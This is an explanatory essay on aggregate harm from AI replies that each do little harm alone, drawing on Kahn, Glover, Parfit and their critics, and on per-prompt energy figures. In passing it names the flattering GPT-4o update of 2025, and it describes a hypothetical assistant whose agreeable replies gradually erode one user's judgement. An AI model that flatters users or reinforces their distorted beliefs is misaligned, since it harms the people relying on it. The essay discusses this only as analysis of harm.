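# Aggregate harm from AI outputs that each do almost nothing

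## How small effects on many people add up

Aggregate harm is the harm that many acts do together, even when each act alone does little or nothing. Philosophers have mostly studied it through cases involving many people, such as drivers who pollute or fishing crews who each take a few too many fish. An AI model used by hundreds of millions of people raises the same problem, except that a single system produces all the acts.

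Suppose a chatbot tells people that cooked rice keeps in the fridge for one day longer than food-safety advice allows. Almost everyone who follows this advice will be fine. But if a hundred million people act on it, and the extra day adds a one-in-a-million chance of serious food poisoning, about a hundred people will fall seriously ill who would otherwise have stayed well. Was it wrong to give the reply, and could someone who read only one of those conversations have seen the problem?

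The second of these matters because most rules for chatbots are single-interaction rules, which judge an output (one reply or action that a model produces in one interaction) using only what is visible in that conversation. A checker who knows the food-safety advice could spot the error about rice but could not see the hundred million, and without it a one-in-a-million risk seems negligible.

### One model, many conversations

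If training leaves a language model with a mistake about rice, everyone who asks it about rice is exposed to that mistake, because they are all using copies of the same model. A model is a very large file of numbers, which its developer sets by training it on text and then on examples of better and worse answers. To deploy it, the company loads copies of the file onto many computers and sends each user's message to one of them. The same message produces much the same probabilities for each next word, whichever copy receives it. The software then picks words partly at random, so two people who ask the same question get different wording but usually the same substance. Replies are also similar because developers tend to put the same standing instructions in front of every conversation. They can still differ for other reasons, such as how a person phrases the question or what the system has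 stored from earlier sessions.

Human advisers make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one. Suppose a hundred million advisers each push one person's opinion by one unit, in a direction chosen by coin toss. Most of the pushes cancel, and the net shift is typically around ten thousand units, the square root of a hundred million. If one model pushes everybody the same way, the net shift is a hundred million units. Effects that push many people in the same direction because they share a cause are called correlated effects. Cancelling helps only where effects can offset one another. For example, when one household throws its rice away too early, that does not help another household that eats its rice too late.

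A hundred million is a modest number by current standards. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026), three times the roughly 400 million it had in February 2025 (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026). Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by late October (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries with a model, also serves more than a billion people a month (Free Press Journal, *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*). Many people use more than one of these products, so the figures can't be added together.

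The number of outputs is less certain. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives OpenAI's latest official count as more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Elfsight, a software vendor, dates that count to mid-2025, when ChatGPT had fewer users, so today's number is probably much higher.

All these outputs result from a much smaller number of release decisions, in which a developer chooses to put a model, or a changed version of it, into use.

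### Four ways to get a large harm from small contributions

In an additive case, each act adds the same small amount of harm, however many others act. Suppose every AI reply opens with a needless sentence that takes two seconds to read. That delay is an imperceptible effect, meaning one too small for the reader to notice. If a hundred million people each read one such reply, they lose more than six years in total.

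In a threshold case, harm begins or rises sharply only when the total passes some level. If an assistant sends drivers down the same quiet side street, traffic keeps moving until the street is full and then jams. The marginal effect of an act is the difference one more such act makes, given what everyone else does. Most of these drivers have a marginal effect close to zero, but the few who arrive just as the street fills up have a large one.

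Emergent harm arises from the pattern of many acts, each harmless on its own. For example, an assistant might give ten million savers the same sensible advice about which funds to hold. Each portfolio is sound, but the market becomes fragile because all ten million savers now have reason to sell on the same day.

The rice example is different because each reply carries a small chance of serious harm, and there are many replies. Nearly all of them do no harm, a few do a lot, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will be harmful.

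Real cases can mix these. For additive cases and for rare serious harm, there is a simple way to estimate the total:

total expected harm = number of outputs × probability of harm × size of harm

It rests on the expected effect of an act, which is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. For the rice, a hundred million outputs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious illness, have an expected effect of a hundred serious illnesses. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day. If, purely for illustration, one reply in ten million led to a serious injury, there would be 250 injuries a day, or about 91,000 a year.

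The sum has to use only the probability of harm that the AI's output adds. Some people would have eaten the old rice anyway, or found the same bad figure on a website, so their illnesses do not belong in the total. The same correction applies when the user does the harm. The relevant measure is then uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model over what they could do without it.

Correlated risks still add up to the same expected harm, but the possible outcomes are different. Suppose that instead of a hundred million separate small risks, there is a single one-in-a-million chance that the model's advice is bad enough to poison everybody who follows it. Expected harm is still a hundred illnesses, but now there will very likely be none, with a tiny chance of a hundred million. A developer who wants above all to avoid disasters has good reason to treat the two situations differently.

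The sum is wrong when the probability or size of each output's harm depends on how many other outputs there are, as it does when there is a threshold. A developer who tests the side-street advice on a thousand drivers may find no delay, and multiplying that zero by a hundred million would wrongly predict no delay at full scale.

Harm can also add up through interactions between acts. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. Repetition can make an answer more believable, and a request can become more persuasive once the user trusts the system. Details that a person shared for separate tasks may reveal much more when someone combines them. Order matters as well, since a later reply can correct an earlier one. In their example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement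 proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the user finds it harder and harder to consider any other explanation. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration of a risk and do not claim that it happens in every system. The harm here builds up within one person over time, whereas the rice harm builds up across people who each ask once. A rule that judges each interaction separately misses both kinds of harm.

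Averages can also hide differences between people. Li and colleagues point to research on adolescents in which the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others and small or absent for the rest. Using the average in the basic sum might give a total near zero and miss a group that was doing badly. It is safer to calculate the sum for each group and to count benefits and harms separately, at least until someone has argued that the benefits make up for the harms.

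### Kahn's definition

*Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023), by the political theorist Elizabeth Kahn, gives the most useful definition for cases where adding up the harm from each act doesn't give the total harm. Kahn defines an aggregative harm as a morally problematic outcome of many distinct acts that nobody has intentionally coordinated. It is *essentially* aggregative if it is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm attributable to the individual acts.

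Whether the example of the two wasted seconds fits the definition depends on the word "wrongful". If costing someone two seconds wrongs nobody, the separate acts contain no wrongful harm, the six lost years exceed that total, and the case qualifies. If it is a very small wrong, the six years only equal the sum of the separate harms, and the case does not qualify. Kahn describes cases in which each act does a little harm and the total is worse than the sum of those harms, which suggests that simple additive cases are not the main target. The rice example also fits awkwardly, because each of the hundred illnesses comes from one particular reply and there is no harm beyond those illnesses. So the definition covers a good part of aggregate harm, but probably not all of it.

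Kahn divides essentially aggregative harms into three types. In threshold cases, acts contribute to some variable, and harm follows when its level passes a threshold or falls between two thresholds. There may be several thresholds, and each contribution may make things slightly worse before the harm jumps at a threshold. More can also be better up to a point, as with a seminar, which suffers if it has too few people or too many. Kahn treats climate change as a threshold case with several unknown tipping points, and notes that other writers classify it differently.

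Insignificant difference cases have no precise threshold. Small changes in the underlying variable make no difference to the harm, but large changes do. Kahn's real-life candidates include gentrification, where no single affluent newcomer prices out the older residents and no particular number of newcomers marks the point at which the harm starts. The standard philosophical example is Derek Parfit's imaginary "harmless torturers", who each raise a victim's pain by too little to feel. Most writers call these differences imperceptible, but Kahn prefers "insignificant" because what counts is whether a difference matters morally, and it can matter without anyone perceiving it. The existence of such cases is disputed, because it is hard to see how a thousand steps could add up to agony if each step adds nothing.

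In compound cases, the harm requires several different kinds of contribution. Kahn imagines people who release three chemicals into a lake. Each chemical is harmless alone, but the three react to form a gas that kills six people. Kahn takes a less tidy example from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young: the risk of homelessness that working-class single mothers face in American cities. Government rules, zoning decisions, landlords' policies and common attitudes all contribute to that risk, and none of them would produce it alone.

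All three types require that the contributors not be one coordinated agent, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. In Kahn's terms, they lack both a shared mechanism for making decisions and the "we" intention of people who act together informally. A company whose staff jointly poison a river does not count, because the company itself is the agent that poisoned it.

People who type prompts into a chatbot plainly meet the condition. It is much less clear whether the model's replies do. Each reply is generated independently of the others, with no coordination between copies of the model, so in that respect the replies resemble the acts of a crowd. But one developer trained the model that produces them all and released it in a single decision, which looks more like one agent affecting many people. If that is the better description, the harm is not essentially aggregative in Kahn's sense,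 and the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 is a practical test of whether a model's replies form one act.

### Harm, wrongness and blame

People often reason badly about such cases because they confuse whether an act harms anyone with whether it is wrong and whether somebody is to blame for it. The rice example shows that these are separate questions. About a hundred of the 100 million replies harmed someone, and the rest harmed nobody. Yet all of them had the same content, and only luck separates the harmful ones from the rest. It would be strange to call a hundred of them wrong and the others fine. If there was a wrong, it seems to lie either in all the replies or in the decision to release a model that gives them.

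Philosophers disagree about whether to judge acts singly or as part of a set. On the single-act view, the only effects that bear on whether an act is wrong are its own. On the set-of-acts view, which Parfit defended, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The two views can agree about the rice, since each reply carries a small expected harm of its own. They disagree when a single act makes no difference, as when one more newcomer moves into a gentrifying street.

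Blame also requires that the agent knew or should have known about the danger, and could have acted otherwise. A developer that tested the model's food advice carefully but missed the error may deserve little blame, even if it should not have released the model. A developer that saw the error in testing and released the model anyway deserves more, even if by luck nobody fell ill.

Kahn distinguishes responsibility for past harm from duties to prevent future harm. With essentially aggregative harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible for the whole outcome and nobody with a clear duty to prevent the next one. People then have a right to protection that no one in particular has a duty to provide. Kahn thinks governments are usually best placed to provide it, because they can assign tasks, share the burdens fairly and enforce compliance. Where governments fail to act, individuals have duties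 to work towards institutions that will, and to avoid contributing when serious harm is close and restraint could still help prevent it.

Relying on individual restraint may not work because some people will not comply. A developer correcting an answer about rice avoids this problem because it can change the model for everyone at once. The problem still arises when the harm depends on what users choose to do, or on several companies whose models all make the same mistake.

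## Parfit's harmless torturers and the wrongness of imperceptible effects

The choice between the single-act view and the set-of-acts view is hardest when no single act makes a noticeable difference. Jonathan Glover described a hypothetical case of this kind in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in Polish in *Etyka*, 2003). A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later they want to do it again, but they have begun to have moral doubts. Then they realize that every lunch consists of a hundred beans, and that nobody can notice the pleasure of eating one bean more or less. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again lose their whole lunch, although no single bandit has made a difference that any of them could notice.

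Glover argues that the bandits' reasoning confuses two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, so one more vote either changes who wins or changes nothing. The beans have only a discrimination threshold, the smallest difference a person can detect, and differences below it are still real. For example, someone who runs a heater during a power shortage might prolong the cut for everybody by a hundredth of a second. Glover proposes a principle of divisibility for such cases. If it takes a hundred such acts to cause a detectable harm, each act has caused a hundredth of that harm. By this principle, a bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred plates has done as much harm as one who steals a whole lunch.

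Glover was less sure about people who act alone. If only one household in the country ignores the appeal to save electricity, the tiny effects never add up to anything detectable, and he was inclined to say that the household does no harm. On this view, the same act can be harmful if enough other people do it too. Glover thought this would seem odd only to someone who assumes that the value of an act never depends on what other people do.

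### Five mistakes

Derek Parfit, also at Oxford, took up Glover's example in a chapter on what he called mistakes in moral mathematics. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, lists five things that people wrongly do when they judge acts by their effects:

1. They credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves, and choose between acts by comparing these shares.
2. They assume that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter.
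3. They ignore very small chances, even when a great many people are at risk or the chance comes up again and again, as it does for a nuclear engineer.
4. They ignore very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. They ignore imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people.

Parfit rejects counting by shares, which may look like Glover's principle. In his example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Four people are ready to go. A fifth could join them or save ten other lives alone elsewhere. By equal shares, the fifth rescuer gets credit for twenty lives by joining and only ten by going elsewhere, and so should join. The ten others would then die, even though the four could have saved the miners without the fifth. Parfit instead compares everything that will happen if the person does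 the act with everything that will happen otherwise. Both methods give the same result for Glover's bandits, because each extra bandit removes exactly one more bean from every plate. In additive cases like this, an equal share of the harm is the same size as the difference each person makes. The two differ when the size of each effect depends on how many others act.

### Water, switches and buttons

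Parfit adapts the beans example into a case about helping. In Drops of Water, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. The cart will go out to the men, who will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit stipulates that the water will only relieve the pain of thirst and won't affect anyone's health. He does this to make his argument harder, since relief from pain is the kind of benefit that most plausibly has to be felt to count.

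A man who has had nothing to drink might notice a thousandth of a pint. But once a hundred people have poured in their water, each man will get at least a tenth of a pint, and one more thousandth is too little to notice. If it isn't, the example can use more people and a smaller fraction. If imperceptible effects could never give anyone a reason to act, none of the other nine hundred would have a reason to pour, and the men would miss nine tenths of the water they could have had. Parfit thinks this is enough to refute that view.

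If one giver holds back, every man gets a thousandth of a pint less, but no man is left with nothing as a result. The benefit of each gift is therefore harder to see than it would be if each giver gave one man a whole pint.

The torture cases have the same structure, with harm in place of help. In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns the switch on a machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim could notice, but the victim ends up in severe pain. In the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each switch still turns a thousand times and the victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

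Parfit adds the Single Torturer to separate what one person does from what the group does. One morning only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as bad as it would be after five hundred turns. The torturer knows this and presses the button. Each victim's pain changes exactly as it would at the five hundred and first turn on an ordinary day.

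The wrong is easiest to explain in the Bad Old Days, because one torturer's thousand turns add up to one victim's agony and nobody has to decide whether a single turn matters. A chatbot that slightly worsens the same user's judgement in every conversation resembles that case. If several companies' chatbots each have a tiny effect on the same people, the companies are more like the Harmless Torturers. If one company's model has a single imperceptible effect on each of a hundred million users, and nothing else adds to it, the company is like the Single Torturer, the case philosophers disagree about most.

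### Can pain get worse without anyone noticing?

Someone might defend the torturers by saying that a pain that doesn't seem any worse isn't any worse. Parfit tests this defence by combining two claims:

(A) Someone's pain cannot become better or worse by an amount that this person could not possibly notice.

(B) "At least as bad as" is transitive when applied to pains. If a person's pain is at least as bad in outcome X as in outcome Y, and at least as bad in Y as in Z, then it is at least as bad in X as in Z.

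The outcomes in the water cart case can be numbered by how many people have poured in their pints. In Outcome 100, each man drinks a tenth of a pint. One more person pours, giving Outcome 101. No man can notice the difference, so by (A) his pain is at least as bad in Outcome 101 as in Outcome 100. For the same reason, it is at least as bad in Outcome 102 as in Outcome 101, and so, by (B), at least as bad in Outcome 102 as in Outcome 100. Repeating this reasoning for each remaining pint shows that a man's pain is at least as bad in Outcome 1000 as in Outcome 100. In other words, a whole pint relieves his thirst no more than a tenth of a pint would. That is absurd, so at least one of (A) and (B) is false.

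Parfit rejects (A). He thinks a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or wants more strongly for it to stop. He also thinks people can be slightly wrong about how much they mind a pain. If he is right, some harms are imperceptible, and an act that imposes one on each of a thousand people may be seriously wrong.

Someone who keeps (A) has to give up (B). It is then possible that no single pint relieves anyone's pain, although all the pints together relieve it greatly, and that no single press of the button makes anyone's pain worse, although all the presses together produce agony. But this doesn't excuse the torturers either, because if harmless acts can add up to agony, the fact that each act is harmless doesn't show that it was permissible. So Parfit concludes that imperceptible effects can make acts wrong, whichever claim we give up.

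Parfit returned to (A) in one of his last talks, at the effective altruism conference EAGxOxford. He imagined an experiment in which volunteers start in mild pain. A bell rings every five seconds, and each time they say whether their pain has got worse since the last bell. The psychologist sometimes increases the painful stimulus slightly and sometimes does nothing. In some versions, the volunteers would answer "no" every time, yet after a few minutes they would clearly be in much more pain than at the start. Parfit compared this to the hour hand of a clock, which moves although nobody can see it moving.

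Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Parfit's Ethics* (2021) that a pain can feel worse without seeming worse. "Seems" can describe how an experience feels or what the person believes about it, and these can differ because a person comparing two moments of pain has to rely on memory, which doesn't keep every detail. Chappell also proves that they do differ somewhere in the torture case. If every state felt exactly like the one before it, the last would feel exactly like the first, which it doesn't. At least one turn of the switch must therefore change how the pain feels, even though the victim can't tell which.

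This proof shows that at least one turn makes the pain feel worse, but it leaves open whether every turn does. Chappell therefore judges each torturer's act by the effect of an average turn. An average turn produces a thousandth of a victim's total increase in pain, and the button delivers that turn to a thousand victims, so a press can be expected to cause as much additional pain as fully torturing one person.

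### One act or a set of acts

This calculation is the single-act explanation of what the Harmless Torturers do wrong. Each torturer slightly increases the suffering of a thousand people, and these increases add up to a lot of suffering. Parfit notes that each torturer does as much harm as in the Bad Old Days, since the victims suffer just as much. The explanation is simple, but only people who reject (A) can use it.

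His other explanation looks at what the torturers do together. Parfit had already argued for the set-of-acts view from the example of two gunmen who simultaneously fire bullets that would each have been fatal alone. For the torturers he states a more detailed principle, C12. It concerns a group whose members could each act in a certain way, where it would be worse if people suffered more. According to C12, a member who acts in that way acts wrongly if:

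- the group would make others suffer if enough members acted in this way;
- it would make them suffer most if all the members did;
- each member knows these facts and believes that enough members will act.

C12 doesn't require any torturer to make anyone's pain worse, but people who accept (A) still can't use it as it stands to explain why the torturers act wrongly. It applies only if suffering is greatest when everyone acts. If one torturer stayed at home, no victim would notice, so by (A) the victims would be in just as much pain. A thousand torturers then cause no more suffering than 999, and C12 doesn't imply that they act wrongly. Parfit saw this objection and said that answering it would take a complicated qualification, which he left out.

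Michael Otsuka later made a general argument of this kind against Parfit's matching view about benefits in *The paradox of group beneficence* (1991). He argued that Parfit's defence of that view implies either that each outcome is less beneficial than itself or that "less beneficial than" is not transitive. In a survey of the problem, *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014), Kai Spiekermann explains that the underlying conflict arises because Parfit needs one set of acts to be the most beneficial but also assumes that adding or removing one act makes no difference. Bart Gruzalski had raised the same problem in 1986, and Parfit withdrew his principle about benefits, C10, in response.

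The Single Torturer case matters because the two explanations have different implications for it. He presses the same button, with the same effect on each victim, as any torturer on a working day. If the large sum of tiny effects makes pressing the button wrong on a working day, it must also make it wrong when he acts alone. If he does nothing wrong, the single-act explanation is false, and only the set-of-acts explanation is left. But if he does act wrongly, the set-of-acts explanation can't account for it, because he isn't acting as part of a group.

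In 1984 Parfit was inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, as Glover presumably would have. He recommended appealing instead to what groups do together, because that was less controversial. That made the group argument easier to accept, but it didn't show that the single-act explanation was wrong. People's resistance to the single-act explanation is understandable, though. On Chappell's arithmetic, someone who presses the button once has done about as much harm as someone who tortures a person all day, even though no victim could ever have cause to resent the person who pressed it.

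### Parfit changes his mind

Four years later, Parfit no longer thought the appeal to groups was needed. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) writes that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are always enough. He was defending act consequentialism, the theory that acts are right or wrong according to their own consequences, but he meant the argument to apply to the part of any moral theory that depends on consequences.

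Much of the draft deals with the other cases that had made Parfit think sets of acts were indispensable. Some were coordination problems, in which, for example, two people must each choose A or B without communicating. The result is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose A, neither could have improved the result alone, and in 1984 Parfit took this to show that judging acts one at a time misses something. In 1988 he replied that people have to act on what they have reason to believe. Each can see that the best outcome is the obvious one to aim for, and can expect the other to see it too, so each has reason to choose B. They may still both choose A if a credible joker has told each that the other will. But then, he wrote, "it is not our theory but the joker who is to blame". He dealt with the gunmen similarly, by looking at what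 each man had reason to expect.

That left the Single Torturer, whom Parfit replaced with a torturer's nephew to keep any feelings about professional torturers out of the example. On a holiday, when nobody else is at work, the uncle offers to let the nephew press the button once, which will slightly increase every victim's painful stimulus, just as it would on an ordinary day. Many people see nothing wrong in this, but Parfit did, and he now had a further argument. Suppose the nephew finds the machines half-primed, as they would be if half the torturers had already pressed their buttons, and the uncle says that lightning caused a short circuit. The nephew is acting alone if this is true, and with five hundred torturers if his uncle is lying. The effect on the victims is the same in either case, and Parfit could not see how it could matter morally whether the rest of the current came from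 people or from lightning. In the same way, someone deciding whether to add a pint to the water cart has no reason to ask whether the water already in it came from other people or from the rain.

The lightning example works against anyone who thinks the nephew's act is wrong only if the uncle is lying. It works less well against someone who thinks joining a group of torturers is wrong for reasons other than its effects, for instance because it makes the nephew an accomplice. Parfit could reply that he was discussing only wrongness that depends on consequences, but defenders of the group explanation could then answer that it was never meant to depend only on consequences.

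Parfit also argued that the appeal to groups relies on the effects of single acts, though the draft only outlines this argument. Anyone who appeals to groups has to say who belongs to the group that does the harm. A person may act just like the others and yet have no effect, like someone who pours a pint into a cart that is already full. To leave such people out, one has to ask whose acts make a real difference, however small. One also has to say how strong each person's reason is. Dividing the total effect equally works only when the average effect of an act equals its marginal effect. When they differ, the relevant effect is the marginal one, which is the effect of a single act.

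Parfit still saw a use for talking about groups. In the Harmless Polluters, a version of the case without torturers, many drivers in a city like Los Angeles fail to repair the devices that clean their exhaust. A driver who considers the effect of this on any one neighbour will feel very little, but may feel more on remembering that the drivers together damage people's health and perhaps kill some of them. Parfit borrowed C. D. Broad's phrase "moral microscope" for this use of the group, since thinking about the group helps people see a wrong whose explanation lies in the single act.

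Parfit thought that what he called Glover pairs were a better aid. In one case of each pair, one person affects one other person, as in the Bad Old Days. In the other, many people affect many people, as in the Harmless Torturers. Parfit held that if the total effects are the same, it makes no moral difference which way they are spread. On this view, a driver should imagine imposing the same total amount of pollution on one person, and judge the real act to be just as bad. He allowed that blame can differ. New recruits who will press the button might have refused to torture one victim all day, and a soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet shows a worse character than a bomber who knowingly kills them from above the clouds.

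The last talk returns to this idea as the Triviality Problem. Parfit states it as claim (Q), that if two situations impose the same burdens on people, neither is worse because the burdens came from many people rather than one. He argues against the common belief that it's better to give one person an extra year of life than to give many people an extra minute each. Suppose each of a million people can help a second group of a million in one of these ways. If each gives a year to a different person, everyone in the second group gains a year. If each gives the whole group an extra minute, everyone in it gains a million minutes, or nearly two years.

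He also gives an example with harms. Each of a million people can avoid an hour of pain by causing either a day of pain to one other person or a millionth of a day of pain, less than a tenth of a second, to each of a million people. Most people would refuse to inflict the day of pain but might consider the fraction of a second trivial. If they all choose the second option, together they avoid a million hours of pain and cause a million days of it.

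These sums show that a policy of ignoring trivial effects can be disastrous when very many people follow it, but not that one person acting alone should prefer the million minutes. The minutes add up to two years for somebody only because a million people hand them out. If there is just one benefactor, each recipient gets only a minute. Someone can consistently think that a year for one person is better than a minute for each of a million people, and still agree with Parfit about the million benefactors. Claim (Q) doesn't settle which the lone benefactor should prefer, because it compares cases in which the same people end up with the same burdens. Parfit had made a similar point in 1988, noting that both members of a Glover pair can leave people with the same distribution of harm.

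In the talk, Parfit went back to defending what he now called the many-acts view, though he still said it was important that one can appeal to the effects of each particular act. His stated reason, much the same as in 1984, was that the many-acts view is less counterintuitive. So the draft and the talk are consistent if Parfit thought that single acts give the deeper explanation and groups of acts the more persuasive one. He didn't say this explicitly in the talk, but it fits what he wrote about the moral microscope. According to a reader's comment below the transcript, his friend Anders Sandberg asked during questions about the moral relevance of Apple laptops starting half a second slower, and Parfit didn't answer.

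### Risk in place of pain

All these arguments rely on imaginary cases in which everyone knows the facts and the only harm is pain. Kristin Shrader-Frechette thought this made them much less useful than they look. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987), written soon after the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, she agreed with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but rejected his reasons.

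Shrader-Frechette objects that if people can be wrong about their own pain, it is unclear what "at least as bad as" describes or how anyone could find out whether it is transitive. Parfit has a reasonable answer. A pain is worse if the person minds it more, and people are good at judging this when the difference is large. The volunteers can't detect the change between two bells, but they know that their pain is worse than it was five minutes ago.

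Shrader-Frechette is more convincing about how Parfit simplifies the problem. Parfit assumes that we know which acts belong together and what they jointly cause. People rarely know this about pollution, and polluters take advantage by denying that the other contributions took place. Fallout from American nuclear tests reached about 400,000 servicemen between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors claimed compensation, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten, because the claimants could not prove all the exposures that together would have caused the damage. In a Michigan case about the drug diethylstilbestrol, nobody could establish which manufacturer had supplied which victim, so the court divided liability by market share. Shrader-Frechette also argues that Parfit's cases are untypical. He treats pain as the only kind of harm, although exposure to a chemical may damage someone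 painlessly, and he considers only whether an act causes harm, not whether it raises the probability of harm.

Shrader-Frechette proposes counting increased risk as a harm in itself, with radiation as the model. One rad (a unit of absorbed dose) causes about 0.0002 cancers, so exposing 5,000 people to one rad each can be expected to cause one cancer. Nobody needs to find the victim or decide whether a single exposure belongs to a harmful set. A turn of the torturers' switch might similarly bring the victim closer to the point at which the next turn will hurt. This approach lets Shrader-Frechette keep (A), since a risk can be a harm without being a pain that nobody notices. Parfit could reply that anyone who keeps (A) must give up (B). Shrader-Frechette answers that transitivity is in doubt only for a few words such as "painful" and "red", and that we lose little by measuring doses and cell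 damage instead.

This seems right for radiation and chemicals, and it describes most real pollution better than the torturer cases do. But it doesn't solve Parfit's own problem. He stipulated that the only harm is pain and that no turn of the switch is noticeable, so it isn't clear what a turn raises the risk of. If it raises the risk that a later turn will hurt, then the last turn of the day raises no such risk, and on this account the last torturer does nothing wrong. Shrader-Frechette also keeps (A) but changes its meaning. By an imperceptible harm, Parfit meant one that the victim could never notice, while Shrader-Frechette means one that no instrument could measure. Someone could easily believe in the first kind and not the second, so part of the disagreement is only verbal.

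### Four claims that cannot all be true

Spiekermann gives the clearest statement of what each side has to give up. He imagines one victim and a great many torturers, each of whom adds an equal fraction of a 1,000-volt shock. He then sets out four claims, each of which looks plausible on its own:

- **Direct Act Consequences.** Whether an act is wrong depends only on the consequences of that act, with everyone else's acts held fixed.
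- **Experienced Harm.** An act can be wrong only if its consequences include harm that somebody experiences, or the expectation of such harm.
- **No Stepwise Harm.** In some situations people experience harm if everyone contributes and none if nobody does, yet one more contribution never changes the harm that anyone experiences.
- **Contribution is Wrong.** Any act that adds to the cause of the harm, here the voltage, is wrong.

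These principles conflict in any situation that No Stepwise Harm describes. Each torturer's press adds to the voltage but changes nothing that the victim experiences. Under Direct Act Consequences, only what this press changes matters, so Experienced Harm implies that the press is not wrong, while Contribution is Wrong implies that it is.

Some philosophers would avoid this problem by denying No Stepwise Harm, since it seems that if no step changes the experience, all the steps together can't change it. Spiekermann replies that this assumes "is experienced as equally harmful as" is transitive, and he thinks it isn't. Many philosophers accept that someone may be unable to tell each colour patch in a row from its neighbour, yet easily see that the patches at the two ends differ. Spiekermann allows that a victim may report no pain at one step and pain at the next, while truthfully adding that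 the two steps feel just alike.

This directly conflicts with Chappell's proof that some turn must change how the pain feels. The two sides disagree because "feels the same" has two meanings. If it means that the two experiences are exactly alike, the relation has to be transitive, and Chappell is right. If it means that the person can't tell them apart, the relation needn't be transitive, and No Stepwise Harm may well be true. It isn't settled which meaning matters morally, but Parfit's side seems to have the better case, because pain is bad because of what it's like to be in it, which is different from a person's ability to compare one moment with another.

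Spiekermann has some sympathy for another option, which is to give up Experienced Harm. If two halves of a piece of butter feel equally heavy, a scale may still show a difference, and it would be silly to refuse to use one. Similarly, a victim with a voltmeter could see the shock rising even when he couldn't feel it. Glover's principle of divisibility also involves giving up Experienced Harm, but Spiekermann thinks Glover's argument for it is weak because it only points out how unpleasant the alternative is. Anyone who gives up Experienced Harm has to explain what is wrong with an act that nobody experiences in any way. They also have to condemn the last of a thousand torturers for pressing his button after the other 999 have pressed theirs, though Spiekermann's intuition is that this press is not wrong.

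He thinks "Contribution is Wrong" is too strong as it stands. Suppose a huge flood is heading for a town, natural processes have already fixed how much water will arrive, and a man sitting on a dyke pours in another pint. The man has added to the cause of the disaster, but it's hard to believe he has done anything wrong.

Spiekermann's own proposal, which he calls a sketch, mainly revises Direct Act Consequences. A torturer should consider small groups of presses that the victim could feel if they all changed together, instead of holding everyone else's acts fixed. Suppose the victim always feels two extra presses but never one. Each torturer's press then belongs to many pairs that would make a noticeable difference. If the other torturer in a pair might or might not press, pressing contributes to expected harm. The Harmless Torturers therefore act wrongly. The Single Torturer doesn't, because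 everything else that affects the victims is already settled, so no pair can make a difference. The man on the dyke is innocent for the same reason.

Spiekermann's verdicts depend heavily on uncertainty about what the other torturers will do. If every torturer is certain to press, none has any chance of being in a pair whose other member stays out. By Spiekermann's test, none of them then acts wrongly, although the victims are in agony every day. He could answer that free choices are never completely certain. But the more reliable the torturers are, the smaller that chance becomes, and so the smaller the expected harm for which he can hold each of them responsible. Parfit's question about the lightning also raises a problem. If 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons, Spiekermann allows the last one to press, but by his test a torturer who gives the victim the same small increase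 earlier in the day acts wrongly.

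## Whether one user's prompt makes a difference to the climate

Parfit's Harmless Polluters were drivers who each made a whole city's air worse by too little for anyone to notice. People who use chatbots are in much the same position. Answering a prompt uses electricity, and generating electricity usually releases carbon dioxide into the atmosphere everyone shares. This is the AI case closest to Parfit's examples because the many agents are the users. They decide how many prompts there are to answer, although the developer decides which model answers and where it runs.

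Philosophers were arguing about whether one car journey makes any difference to the climate long before chatbots existed, and most of their arguments also apply to prompts. Several depend on how large the effect of a single act is, and there are now reasonable estimates of this for prompts.

### Electricity and emissions

The best figure for an ordinary prompt comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that served the Gemini assistant in May 2025. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than a television uses in nine seconds. The chips running the model used 0.14 Wh of this, and the rest went to their host computers, idle machines held in reserve and overheads such as cooling. The figure excludes training, external networks and the user's own device.

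Other estimates are close to this. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published figures and arrived at 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

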